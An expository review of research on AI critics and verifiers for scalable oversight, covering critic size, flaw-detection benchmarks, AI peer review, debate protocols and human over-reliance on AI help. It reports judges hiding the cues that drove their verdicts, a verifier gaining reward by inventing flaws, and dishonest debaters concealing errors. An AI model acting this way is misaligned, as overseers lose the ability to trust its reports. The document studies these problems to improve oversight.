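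A developer can use extra computation to run several critics instead of one large one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a method that combines the verdicts of many weak verifiers to choose among repeated attempts at a problem, though it doesn't produce a critique. Other selection methods stopped improving after a few attempts, while Weaver kept getting closer to a perfect selector. It also brought systems of 8-billion-parameter models closer to the performance of 70-billion-parameter ones. Combining verifiers should work best when they make different mistakes, which is a reason to draw them from different model families.

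### Small critics for larger answer models

Xi and colleagues found that a critic with 3 billion parameters improved answer models of every size they tested. This is good evidence that a critic can be smaller than the model it criticizes. But the small critic was trained on critiques written by GPT-4o, a much more capable model, so it got some of the benefit of scale through its training data. The answer models had also been trained on about 8,000 examples of revising a solution in response to a critique.

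*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tested small critics without this preparation. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, answered a question, a related model with 3.8 billion parameters criticized the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. On an instruction-following test, Phi-4's success rate rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, it rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, or about three questions out of 198. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve only 40% of them raised a stronger model's score by two problems, from 71.7% to 75.0%.

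These comparisons lack an important control, because the researchers never had Phi-4 revise an answer without a critique. Some or all of the improvement over its first answers could come from having a second attempt.

Another of their comparisons suggests that the second attempt mattered a good deal. The researchers behind *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* also had Phi-4 revise with deliberately bad critiques. Where possible, they chose ones that had previously led it to change a correct answer to an incorrect one. The table shows how often at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded:

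| | Following instructions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Revision with the weak model's critiques | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Revision with the worst critiques | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On instructions, revising with even the worst critiques scored ten points higher than not revising, so most of the benefit did not depend on good criticism and may have come from simply asking the model to look again. On the science questions, the worst critiques brought no benefit, which suggests that the content of the critiques mattered more there. The science comparison is imperfect, however, because the questions are multiple-choice and the model succeeds if any of its attempts is right. A critique that makes the model switch answers more often can raise the score without making any single answer more reliable.

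The researchers then trained Phi-4 on its critique-guided behavior, and its average success at following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% without any critique at test time. But they kept a critique for training only if it had led to a correct revision. This filter requires knowing which revisions are correct, so the weak critic was not the stronger model's only source of supervision.

A person who could not have solved the problem would also need more from a critique than a strong model does. For instance, the critique would have to include which boundary case fails, not just a warning that a boundary case needs checking.

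*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) examined how models of different sizes respond to criticism. Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters answered three textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory, and the same 70-billion-parameter critic advised both. The critic could see a reference solution, which it was instructed not to reveal, so it did not have to find the flaws unaided. With this critic, the smaller model's score rose by 13.3 points out of 100 over up to four rounds and the larger model's by 13.4, so the size of the answer model made almost no difference to how much it improved. The larger model still finished with the higher score.

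### Flaws that experts have marked

A program can check a Sudoku solution but can't judge whether an explanation of a surgical decision is misleading, so Recchia and colleagues had specialists mark the errors for *FindTheFlaws*. Surgeons, general practitioners, lawyers, and speakers of Lojban, a constructed language, reviewed model-written arguments sentence by sentence. The main Lojban reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language. For the science questions, 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates, edited flawed solutions until the errors were subtle enough to deceive a non-expert with internet access.

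Recchia and colleagues then prompted models to classify each solution as flawed or not and to identify any error. They used a Claude model to check whether the identified error matched the one the experts had described. On the medical questions, the best model identified the expert-described error in 80% of flawed answers, compared with 34% for an individual clinician. On the science questions, the best model identified the first error in 69% of flawed solutions.

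The medical comparison probably understates the clinicians' ability. Their own answers matched the official exam key only 51 to 59% of the time. Most had trained in the United Kingdom, while the questions came from American exams, so some of their apparent mistakes may have been differences in medical practice. In Lojban, where the standard was clearer, the best model and the human expert both scored about 87%.

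Recchia and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3 the correct science solution next to the flawed one, and it then named the first error in 79% of cases. Models could therefore probably have described some of the errors they missed if they had known the right answer. Larger models generally know more about the subject, which should help with these errors. o3 still did not name the first error in the other 21% of cases, which suggests that even a reader who has the correct solution may not agree with the experts about where a flawed one first goes wrong.

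Models can also rank differently depending on whether they are scored on their verdicts or their explanations. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but it was worse at naming the error. A benchmark that scored only verdicts would not have shown this weakness.

The hardest task was finding the flaw in arguments that reached a correct conclusion for the wrong reasons, such as a correct claim that a program has a bug, followed by a description of the wrong bug. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments, compared with a human baseline of 26%. A misleading critique of a flawed answer has the same form, so neither a second model nor a second person can be relied on to catch one.

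These results compare models of different capability more than models of different size. Most of the models' sizes are not public, and the models also differ in training and in how long they reason. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was the weakest on several tasks, so a large parameter count did not guarantee good criticism.

### Reviews of scientific papers

Peer review is closer to a critic's real purpose, because nobody has a complete list of a new paper's flaws. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own human reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others. The models could read the supplementary files, run code and search the web. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of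 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. One AI reviewer noticed that a paper's code used a mathematical method that could fail when two inputs became nearly identical. It quoted the relevant line of code and the software's documentation, and reproduced the failure.

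The format of the reviews probably explains some of the AI reviewers' lead on the combined measure. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and required quoted evidence for each. Human reviewers wrote almost nine criticisms on average and had no reason to leave out small points. The limit makes the AI reviewers select their most important criticisms, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a stricter test for them. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its level of significance only 60% of the time.

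No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, close to the 84% for criticisms that human reviewers had also made, though they less often considered them highly significant. An AI reviewer can therefore find flaws that human reviewers miss. The AI reviewers' typical mistakes included misunderstanding the methods of a particular subfield, losing track of material spread over many files, and treating minor issues as serious.

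The AI reviewers also repeated one another, even though the three models came from different companies. Two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of a paper in 21% of comparisons, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, roughly what another human reviewer would raise, and three AI reviewers together raised 46%. An editor who replaced all the human reviewers with AI would lose many of the criticisms that people make.

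Judging which research is worth doing is a different skill from finding faults in a finished paper. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on choosing between proposals for AI safety research. When Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models in November 2026, they scored near or below chance. Newer models are better at most tasks with a checkable answer, but this result suggests that the improvement does not automatically extend to judging the value of research.

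## Whether critics say what they can detect

Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities in the same model to find out how many of the flaws it detects appear in its critiques: answering a question well, telling whether an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. If models are better at detecting flaws than explaining them, a larger critic could detect many more flaws but include only some of them in the critiques the evaluator reads.

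### Putting three abilities on one scale

The three abilities normally produce different kinds of score, so the researchers measured each by the quality of the resulting answers. They had a model write two answers to the same question and kept one. To test the discriminator, they kept the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. To test critiques, they had the model criticize both answers, asked a person to rate how valid and severe each criticism was, and kept the answer that fared better in those ratings. The baseline was a single answer, with no selection.

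If a discriminator judged answers to different questions, it could score well just by recognizing hard questions, which get more bad answers, even if it could not tell a good answer to a hard question from a bad one. Having it choose between answers to the same question avoids this problem.

One way to express the result is a win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the same model, counting a tie as half a win. With no selection, the win rate is 50%. For tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, let $a$ be the model's original accuracy and $A$ its accuracy after selection. Then

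$$\text{win rate}=\frac{1+A-a}{2}$$

Suppose the model gets 60% of answers right. A perfect selector choosing between two answers fails only when both are wrong, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Accuracy therefore rises to 84%, and the win rate is (1 + 0.84 − 0.60)/2 = 62%. The choice matters only in the 48% of pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. A discriminator that chooses correctly in three quarters of those pairs reaches 72% accuracy and a win rate of 56%.

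The room for improvement shrinks as the model gets better. At 95% original accuracy, even a perfect selector has a win rate of only 52.4%. On tasks like these, the gap between discriminator and critic can therefore narrow with scale just because fewer pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer.

### Detection stayed ahead on summaries

On summaries, selecting answers with either the discriminator or the critiques gave better results than taking a single answer, and the discriminator gave the larger improvement. The difference between the two stayed about the same across the five model sizes. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also became better at detecting flaws, so their ability to explain flaws still lagged behind their ability to detect them.

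On the exact tasks, a program checked the critiques instead of a person. The discriminator did better on logical formulas, while critiques did better on addition, alphabetizing and multiple-choice questions about a text. As models grew, critiques may have improved relative to the discriminator on most of these tasks, but they got worse relative to it on the multiple-choice questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap between the two depends on the task and that it is unclear whether developers can close it in general.

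### How checking flatters the critic

It seems odd that a model could explain errors better than it could detect them, but the likely reason is that only its criticisms were checked. The model had to criticize every answer, including correct ones. Because the checker threw out invalid criticisms, guessing could improve the model's results as a critic, whereas nothing corrected its mistakes as a discriminator.

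When one answer in a pair is right and the other is wrong, a checker who never errs rejects every criticism of the right answer. If the criticism of the wrong answer is valid half the time, the researchers choose correctly in those cases and choose at random in the rest, so they are right 75% of the time. This critic looks as good as a discriminator that is right in 75% of such pairs, even though it failed to name the error in half of them.

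Random critiques also provide some of this benefit. One of the study's examples has two questions with four options each. If one of the two answers is wrong, only one of the six possible corrections is valid, so a random critique succeeds one time in six. A perfect checker using such critiques would choose correctly in 58% of pairs.

An evaluator working with a critic would get the same benefit, so the benefit isn't just an artifact. But it does mean that a good critique score doesn't show that the model could tell its valid criticisms from its invalid ones. Saunders and colleagues suggested replacing the checker with the model's own helpfulness score. They suspected that critiques would then do worse than the discriminator on the exact tasks too, but did not test this.

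People chose better answers when they judged eight critiques of each summary than when they judged only the one the model scored highest, and both methods worked better than using a single unselected critique. The discriminator still seemed to do better than all three, so its lead was not only due to the critic having had a single attempt.

### Choosing between an honest and a misleading summary

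Another test used no human checker. Saunders and colleagues reused their pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries, and measured how often their largest model picked the honest one under two methods. In the first, the discriminator chose based on its estimate of whether each summary was flawed. In the second, the model wrote several critiques of each summary and used its helpfulness score for the best critique as the measure of how bad the summary was.

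The second method became more accurate with more critiques, but its accuracy seemed to level off below the discriminator's. This tested the simplest form of debate, in which an answer is accepted only if the criticism fails. The result suggests that, for summaries, a developer would get a better training signal from people's direct judgments of whether an answer is flawed than from this method.

The helpfulness score may have been the weak point, because it estimates whether a complaint is legitimate, not how serious it is. In one of the study's samples, a summary of a speech on human rights misspelled "principles" as "principals," and the model gave a critique of the spelling a helpfulness score of 0.73 out of 1. A spelling mistake in the honest summary could therefore outweigh a hidden falsehood in the misleading one. Saunders and colleagues thought a severity score would work better.

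The researchers argue that critiques are worth developing even if the discriminator is more accurate, because a discriminator needs people to label flawed answers, and people can't label flaws they don't recognize. Suppose there is a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A discriminator trained on human labels would learn to approve code that contains it. A critic trained to write criticisms that people can confirm might point it out, and a programmer could then check.

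### Unstated knowledge or unstatable cues

One possible explanation for the discriminator's lead on summaries is that the model has specific information about a flaw, such as a date that contradicts the source, but leaves it out of the critique. Evaluators need that information, and better training might get the model to include it.

Alternatively, the discriminator may rely on cues other than flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognize a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor's summaries often attract criticism. Knowing this would not help an evaluator. Style can't explain the discriminator's lead on logical formulas, because a program generated those problems, though the discriminator might have picked up other regularities in them.

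Language models respond to cues that their explanations leave out. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached a false label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. When the texts were creative writing, swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first text by 71 percentage points. When they were factual explanations, it shifted GPT-4o's rate by 30 points. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in its reasons.

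Larger size did not clearly make the models harder to sway. Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, shifted about as much as Gemma 3, with 27 billion. Both often mentioned the date when judging factual explanations, but it still influenced their choices. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that cues about length and confidence changed both the verdicts and the stated reasons, even when the two summaries were identical. One remedy it tests has the judge record quoted evidence before choosing, then score only from that record.

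These findings show that a gap between verdict and explanation can come from bias as well as from hidden knowledge. They don't show which caused the gap in 2022, because the discriminator in that study was better at choosing good summaries, while the false labels carried no information about quality.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for unstated knowledge more directly with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. *Inside-Out* (2025) used one to rank possible answers to factual questions. In all three models tested, this ranking was more accurate than any based on the models' outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. The result makes it plausible that models hold usable information they don't express, though the study didn't test critiques.

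Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, took arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to one step with a wrong one, for example by multiplying it by ten or by adding where the problem called for multiplication. Given one problem with an error and one without, a probe gave the faulty one the higher score over 98% of the time. But when the researchers asked the models how confident they were, the models almost always gave the lowest or highest rating, and they were wrong about equally often with either.

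The probe's success has limited practical use. The probe could barely predict whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer. When it raised an alarm and the researchers told the model to recheck its work, the model spoiled correct solutions about as often as it fixed wrong ones. An alarm that doesn't locate the error may help a person just as little. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Goel and colleagues asked them for a confidence rating, not a critique.

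A related experiment found that models often recover from errors without pointing them out. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one case the mistake carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. Three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, did this on 55 to 78% of grade-school problems. They openly corrected the mistake less than 6% of the time.

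The models might have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from the start. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, which left the models with only the faulty reasoning. The models still silently corrected some errors.

In this experiment, the kind of model mattered more than its size. All three R1 models rarely corrected their mistakes openly, but the smaller Qwen3-4B openly corrected 43% of its mistakes in grade-school problems and 82% in competition problems. If that holds for critics, a developer could get them to report more of what they detect by changing their training than by adding parameters.

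There is much less evidence that models silently detect their own natural errors. Without planted mistakes, the reasoning of the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the grade-school problems, and its final answer corrected only about one in nine of these. A self-critic has to find natural errors, so tests with planted ones probably exaggerate how much it detects but does not report.

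Phan and colleagues also found a way to make models state more of the errors they can detect. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between silent recoveries and ordinary answers, then added that difference while a model looked for mistakes in other solutions. On a set of mathematics solutions, the models found the error in about 5% more of the faulty ones. Subtracting the difference made them worse at this. The gain is modest, but it required neither a larger model nor further training.

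### Training for reasons as well as verdicts

A common way to train a model judge is to reward correct verdicts, which does nothing to make its explanations accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked 19 models to choose between two answers and list their reasons, then counted how many of the human experts' reasons each list contained. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 pointed out that one set ran over the limit and left out the game's name. The smaller o3-mini chose the same set as o3, but its reasons were that the set had "Under 100 Characters" in its heading and used emojis.

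Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini gave only about half as many of the experts' reasons. Gemini 3 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same direction. This suggests that a smaller model can match a larger one's verdicts well before it can match its explanations. If so, scale matters more for a critic than verdict scores suggest. But the companies don't publish these models' sizes, and the models may also differ in training. Even the best model gave only around 40% of the experts' reasons, though some of the models' other reasons may have been valid.

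Wang and colleagues then trained judges in two ways. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the share of expert reasons fell from 25% to 21%, while reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they rewarded a correct verdict only to the extent that the reasons matched the experts', the share of expert reasons rose to 37%. The improvement barely carried over to creative writing, where the share went from 24% to 25%.

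Training can also improve the explanations without changing the verdicts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to find problems in mathematical proofs and score each proof. At first they rewarded it for matching human experts' scores, but it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. So they trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made its judgment part of the reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate.

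The second model also graded that improvement, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to score well with that grader. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model for assessing its own proofs accurately. On competition problems that it could not fully solve, the trained model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

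*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that another training method produces high-quality critiques. Of 600 critiques that had led a model to correct a wrong answer, 93.3% received a high rating. But that sample leaves out every case in which the critic detected a flaw and explained it too poorly for the model to fix, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them remains.

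### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic sometimes has good reason to believe an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

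They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But a debater who could always say which one was false could use that ability to find the factors, which is far harder than proving that they exist.

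An expert's confidence sometimes comes from experience. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. A larger critic may have more of this kind of knowledge, so its ability to detect flaws could improve faster than its ability to explain them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither model can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

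In code review, the estimator could rate the parts of a program where bugs are likely as doubtful without naming a bug, and the prover would have to supply enough reliable tests to overcome that doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. The critic would therefore need to be roughly as powerful as the answer model.

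The method's drawback is that it rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being right. If the estimator gives each step a 99% chance, it gives the whole argument only a 37% chance, even if every step is correct. To win reliably, the prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences in probability, and for some true answers it may not be able to find one.

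## What evaluators do with critiques

Even when a critic states a flaw clearly, people make predictable mistakes in deciding whether to believe the critique. In most experiments on these mistakes, people saw a suggested answer or an explanation instead of a critique, so the results only partly apply to critics.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. An evaluator shows it by marking a program down for a memory leak the critic reported, without reading the relevant lines. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor information that supports existing beliefs. An evaluator who has just read that a contract summary is wrong may search the contract for clauses that support the complaint and overlook the clause that refutes it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or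 answer one sees. If a critic suggests a grade of 2 out of 5, an evaluator who would have given a 4 without the critic may settle on a 3.

### Judging a model that is right 75% of the time

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people worked with a model they knew was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They estimated how likely each option was to be correct, questioned the model, and then revised their estimates. They could not search the internet. The researchers chose the questions so that the model got exactly three of each person's four right. Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

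Participants' overall accuracy was 71%, below the model's own 75%, but it differed sharply depending on whether the model was right. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly in 72 of 192 cases (38%), which is worse than a coin toss. The overall figure implies that they were right in about 82% of cases when the model was right.

Participants sensed some of the model's mistakes. The average change in their estimates would take an undecided person to about 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer in that conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. So only about a fifth of the people who faced a wrong answer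 checked it in the way oversight requires, and they would have had less to catch if the model had made the same mistake consistently.

Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. They were also less inclined to side with the model. An undecided person would have moved to about 74% confidence in its answer with the arguments, compared with 83% without them. This caution made their probability estimates less accurate overall. When a model is right three times in four, trusting it is usually correct, so a method that encourages doubt can look unhelpful on average even if it helps people catch more errors.

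In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions from similar fields. They recorded their initial view of each question, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those given the list scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on GPT-4's lists were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

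Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This happened even among participants who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, whether or not the claim mattered. In one question, participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences, differing by one word, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Someone who looked up "at the funeral" would find that GPT-4 had translated it correctly, but that wouldn't help them choose, because both sentences begin with the same translation of that phrase. A critique that surrounds a false conclusion with accurate quotations could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

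Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%, so online sources may have been misleading on some questions. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. That could be chance in such a small group, but reading the model's answer first may have held good researchers back.

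### Gains that come from people's own knowledge

Bowman and colleagues' earlier experiment was more encouraging because people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues attribute part of the gain on exam questions to people answering from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise copying the model. Their evidence is that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

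Message counts are weak evidence for this, because a hard question leads to both more messages and more mistakes. But a simple calculation shows that the strategy could have produced the whole gain. Suppose a person knows a share $k$ of the answers for certain, and the model gets a share $m$ right whether or not the person knows the answer. By answering what they know and copying the rest, the person scores

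$$k+(1-k)m$$

which is $k(1-m)$ more than the model scores alone. On four-option questions, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, like Bowman and colleagues' participants. If that person copies a model that is right 66% of the time instead of guessing, the score rises to 81%. This is more than the 75% that the participants achieved, and it takes no skill at judging what the model says.

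The advantage shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would add only about 2 points to the model's score. The formula may overestimate this gain, because a better model is especially likely to know what ordinary people know.

This account doesn't explain all of Bowman and colleagues' results. On their questions about long stories, people working with the model also did better than people alone or the model alone, but the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

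*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with 420 ordinary people on questions about science, facts, long texts and deceptive behavior by AI assistants. The majority of people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Always choosing correctly between the two answers would have raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to about 78%. The best method the researchers tried, which relied on how confident the model and the people were, reached 69.3%. Experts might have contributed more, particularly on the graduate-level science questions.

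Older research on people working with AI found a similar pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarize them, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower accuracy. The losses were in decision-making tasks, which is the kind of work an evaluator does. The most recent experiments, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall effect either way. These comparisons are also stricter than uplift, which doesn't take the critic's own accuracy into account.

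### Suggested answers and critiques

In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues gave 46 people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had little confidence, with a short explanation of each answer. Participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A person's approval was therefore weak evidence that the model was right. If the model were right half the time, only 56% of the adopted suggestions would come from cases where it was right.

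The suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model got right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on questions it got wrong. The smaller increase could be due to chance, and the 12-point difference between the two increases has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. People did no worse with the suggestions even on questions the model got wrong, though Xu and colleagues take the difference between the increases as a sign of over-reliance. Some of the people who adopted a wrong suggestion would have chosen the same answer without it.

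The researchers also noticed signs of anchoring. On some hard questions, the model's second suggestion was correct, but people didn't use it and seemed to have given more weight to the first. Critics could cause the same problem. Saunders and colleagues listed critiques in order of the model's helpfulness score, which may have drawn evaluators toward the ones the model ranked highest.

A critique can show the evaluator where to look, as the one about the /safedir function did, whereas checking a suggested answer may require solving the whole problem. But a critique that contains only a low grade or a general complaint is much like a suggested answer, because the evaluator can accept it without checking anything.

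Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared help that contained a judgment with help that contained only source material. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one said that a study done in Scotland took place in Alberta. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

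Accuracy was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation, but the differences were not statistically significant. However, the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Help | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
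|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | about 81% | about 84% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | about 40% | about 98% |

People who read an explanation caught about half as many wrong answers as people who saw the matching paragraphs. Most of the shortfall came from answers that summarized or listed several points, which have more to verify. Those who read explanations reported no more trust in them than other groups did in their source material, but they reported more trust in the AI that wrote the answers.

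The design of Irons and colleagues' study probably exaggerates the danger of explanations. They instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A critic argues against the answer, so the same misplaced trust would lead evaluators to reject sound answers rather than accept wrong ones.

### Help that people can check

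People get better results when they can compare the AI's help with a source. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on an AI fact-checker when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. For the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, showing only search results and selected quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

That study also produced a gain over both the AI and people working alone. The AI rated 1,918 sentences, and people's ratings replaced its own on the 280 where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these, a majority vote of people without help was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Across all the sentences, accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% when people without help rated the uncertain sentences, and 91.3% when those people saw the quoted evidence. The method works only if the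 AI's confidence shows where people are likely to do better. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model's confidence did not predict its accuracy on conversations in which an AI assistant might have been deceptive.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is an exception to the pattern that people assisted by a stronger AI do worse than the AI alone. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement, and assisted reviewers generally did better than the AI. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and they gained more from following its correct advice than they lost from following its bad advice.

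*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows how expert evaluators treat comments that may be wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone, rating ten qualities from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

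The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the scores the AI got right. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. They also caught more of the undeserved praise (51%) than of the undeserved criticism (40%). That difference may not be reliable with so few errors, but it matters for AI critics because a critic that reports a spurious flaw is making an undeserved criticism.

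Experts who noticed a bad score rarely changed their own. They changed 17% of their scores where the AI was right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. Changing so few scores protected them from bad advice but limited what they gained from good advice. On scores without planted errors, their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' original scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

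A checkable critique can point evaluators to an error they missed. In one case, a biology video said that DNA replicates during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The AI correctly objected that replication happens before division begins. All 12 experts had accepted the video's explanation, although one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The critique gives evaluators a reason to check the timing, which they can do in a biology textbook.

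Specific warnings can also help beginners. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 people programming a robot arm and found fewer safety violations when the system pointed out problems such as a joint moving faster than one meter per second. The critics were fixed rules that measured the robot's movements, so they did not invent plausible flaws as a language model can. Users could also press a button to have a language model attempt a fix, so the study does not show how well they judged the warnings.

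### Which remedies work

Showing evidence without a verdict is the best-supported remedy tested so far. Jain and colleagues and Irons and colleagues both found that it avoided the excessive trust that AI explanations produced. But people who saw only the matching paragraphs rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not always contain enough information to confirm them. In the fact-checking study, the evidence stopped helping once people had practiced the task, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate. A critic cannot withhold its verdict completely, since every critique implies that something is wrong, but it can quote the passage at fault and leave out the overall grade and confidence score.

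Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's view, for example by asking for their own judgment first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It is evidently not enough by itself, because participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments gave their own estimate first and still moved toward wrong answers. Dong and colleagues' experts also judged first, but they seldom changed their scores. One likely reason is that the experts had teaching experience, whereas the people answering questions about Lojban and surgery were close to guessing at the start.

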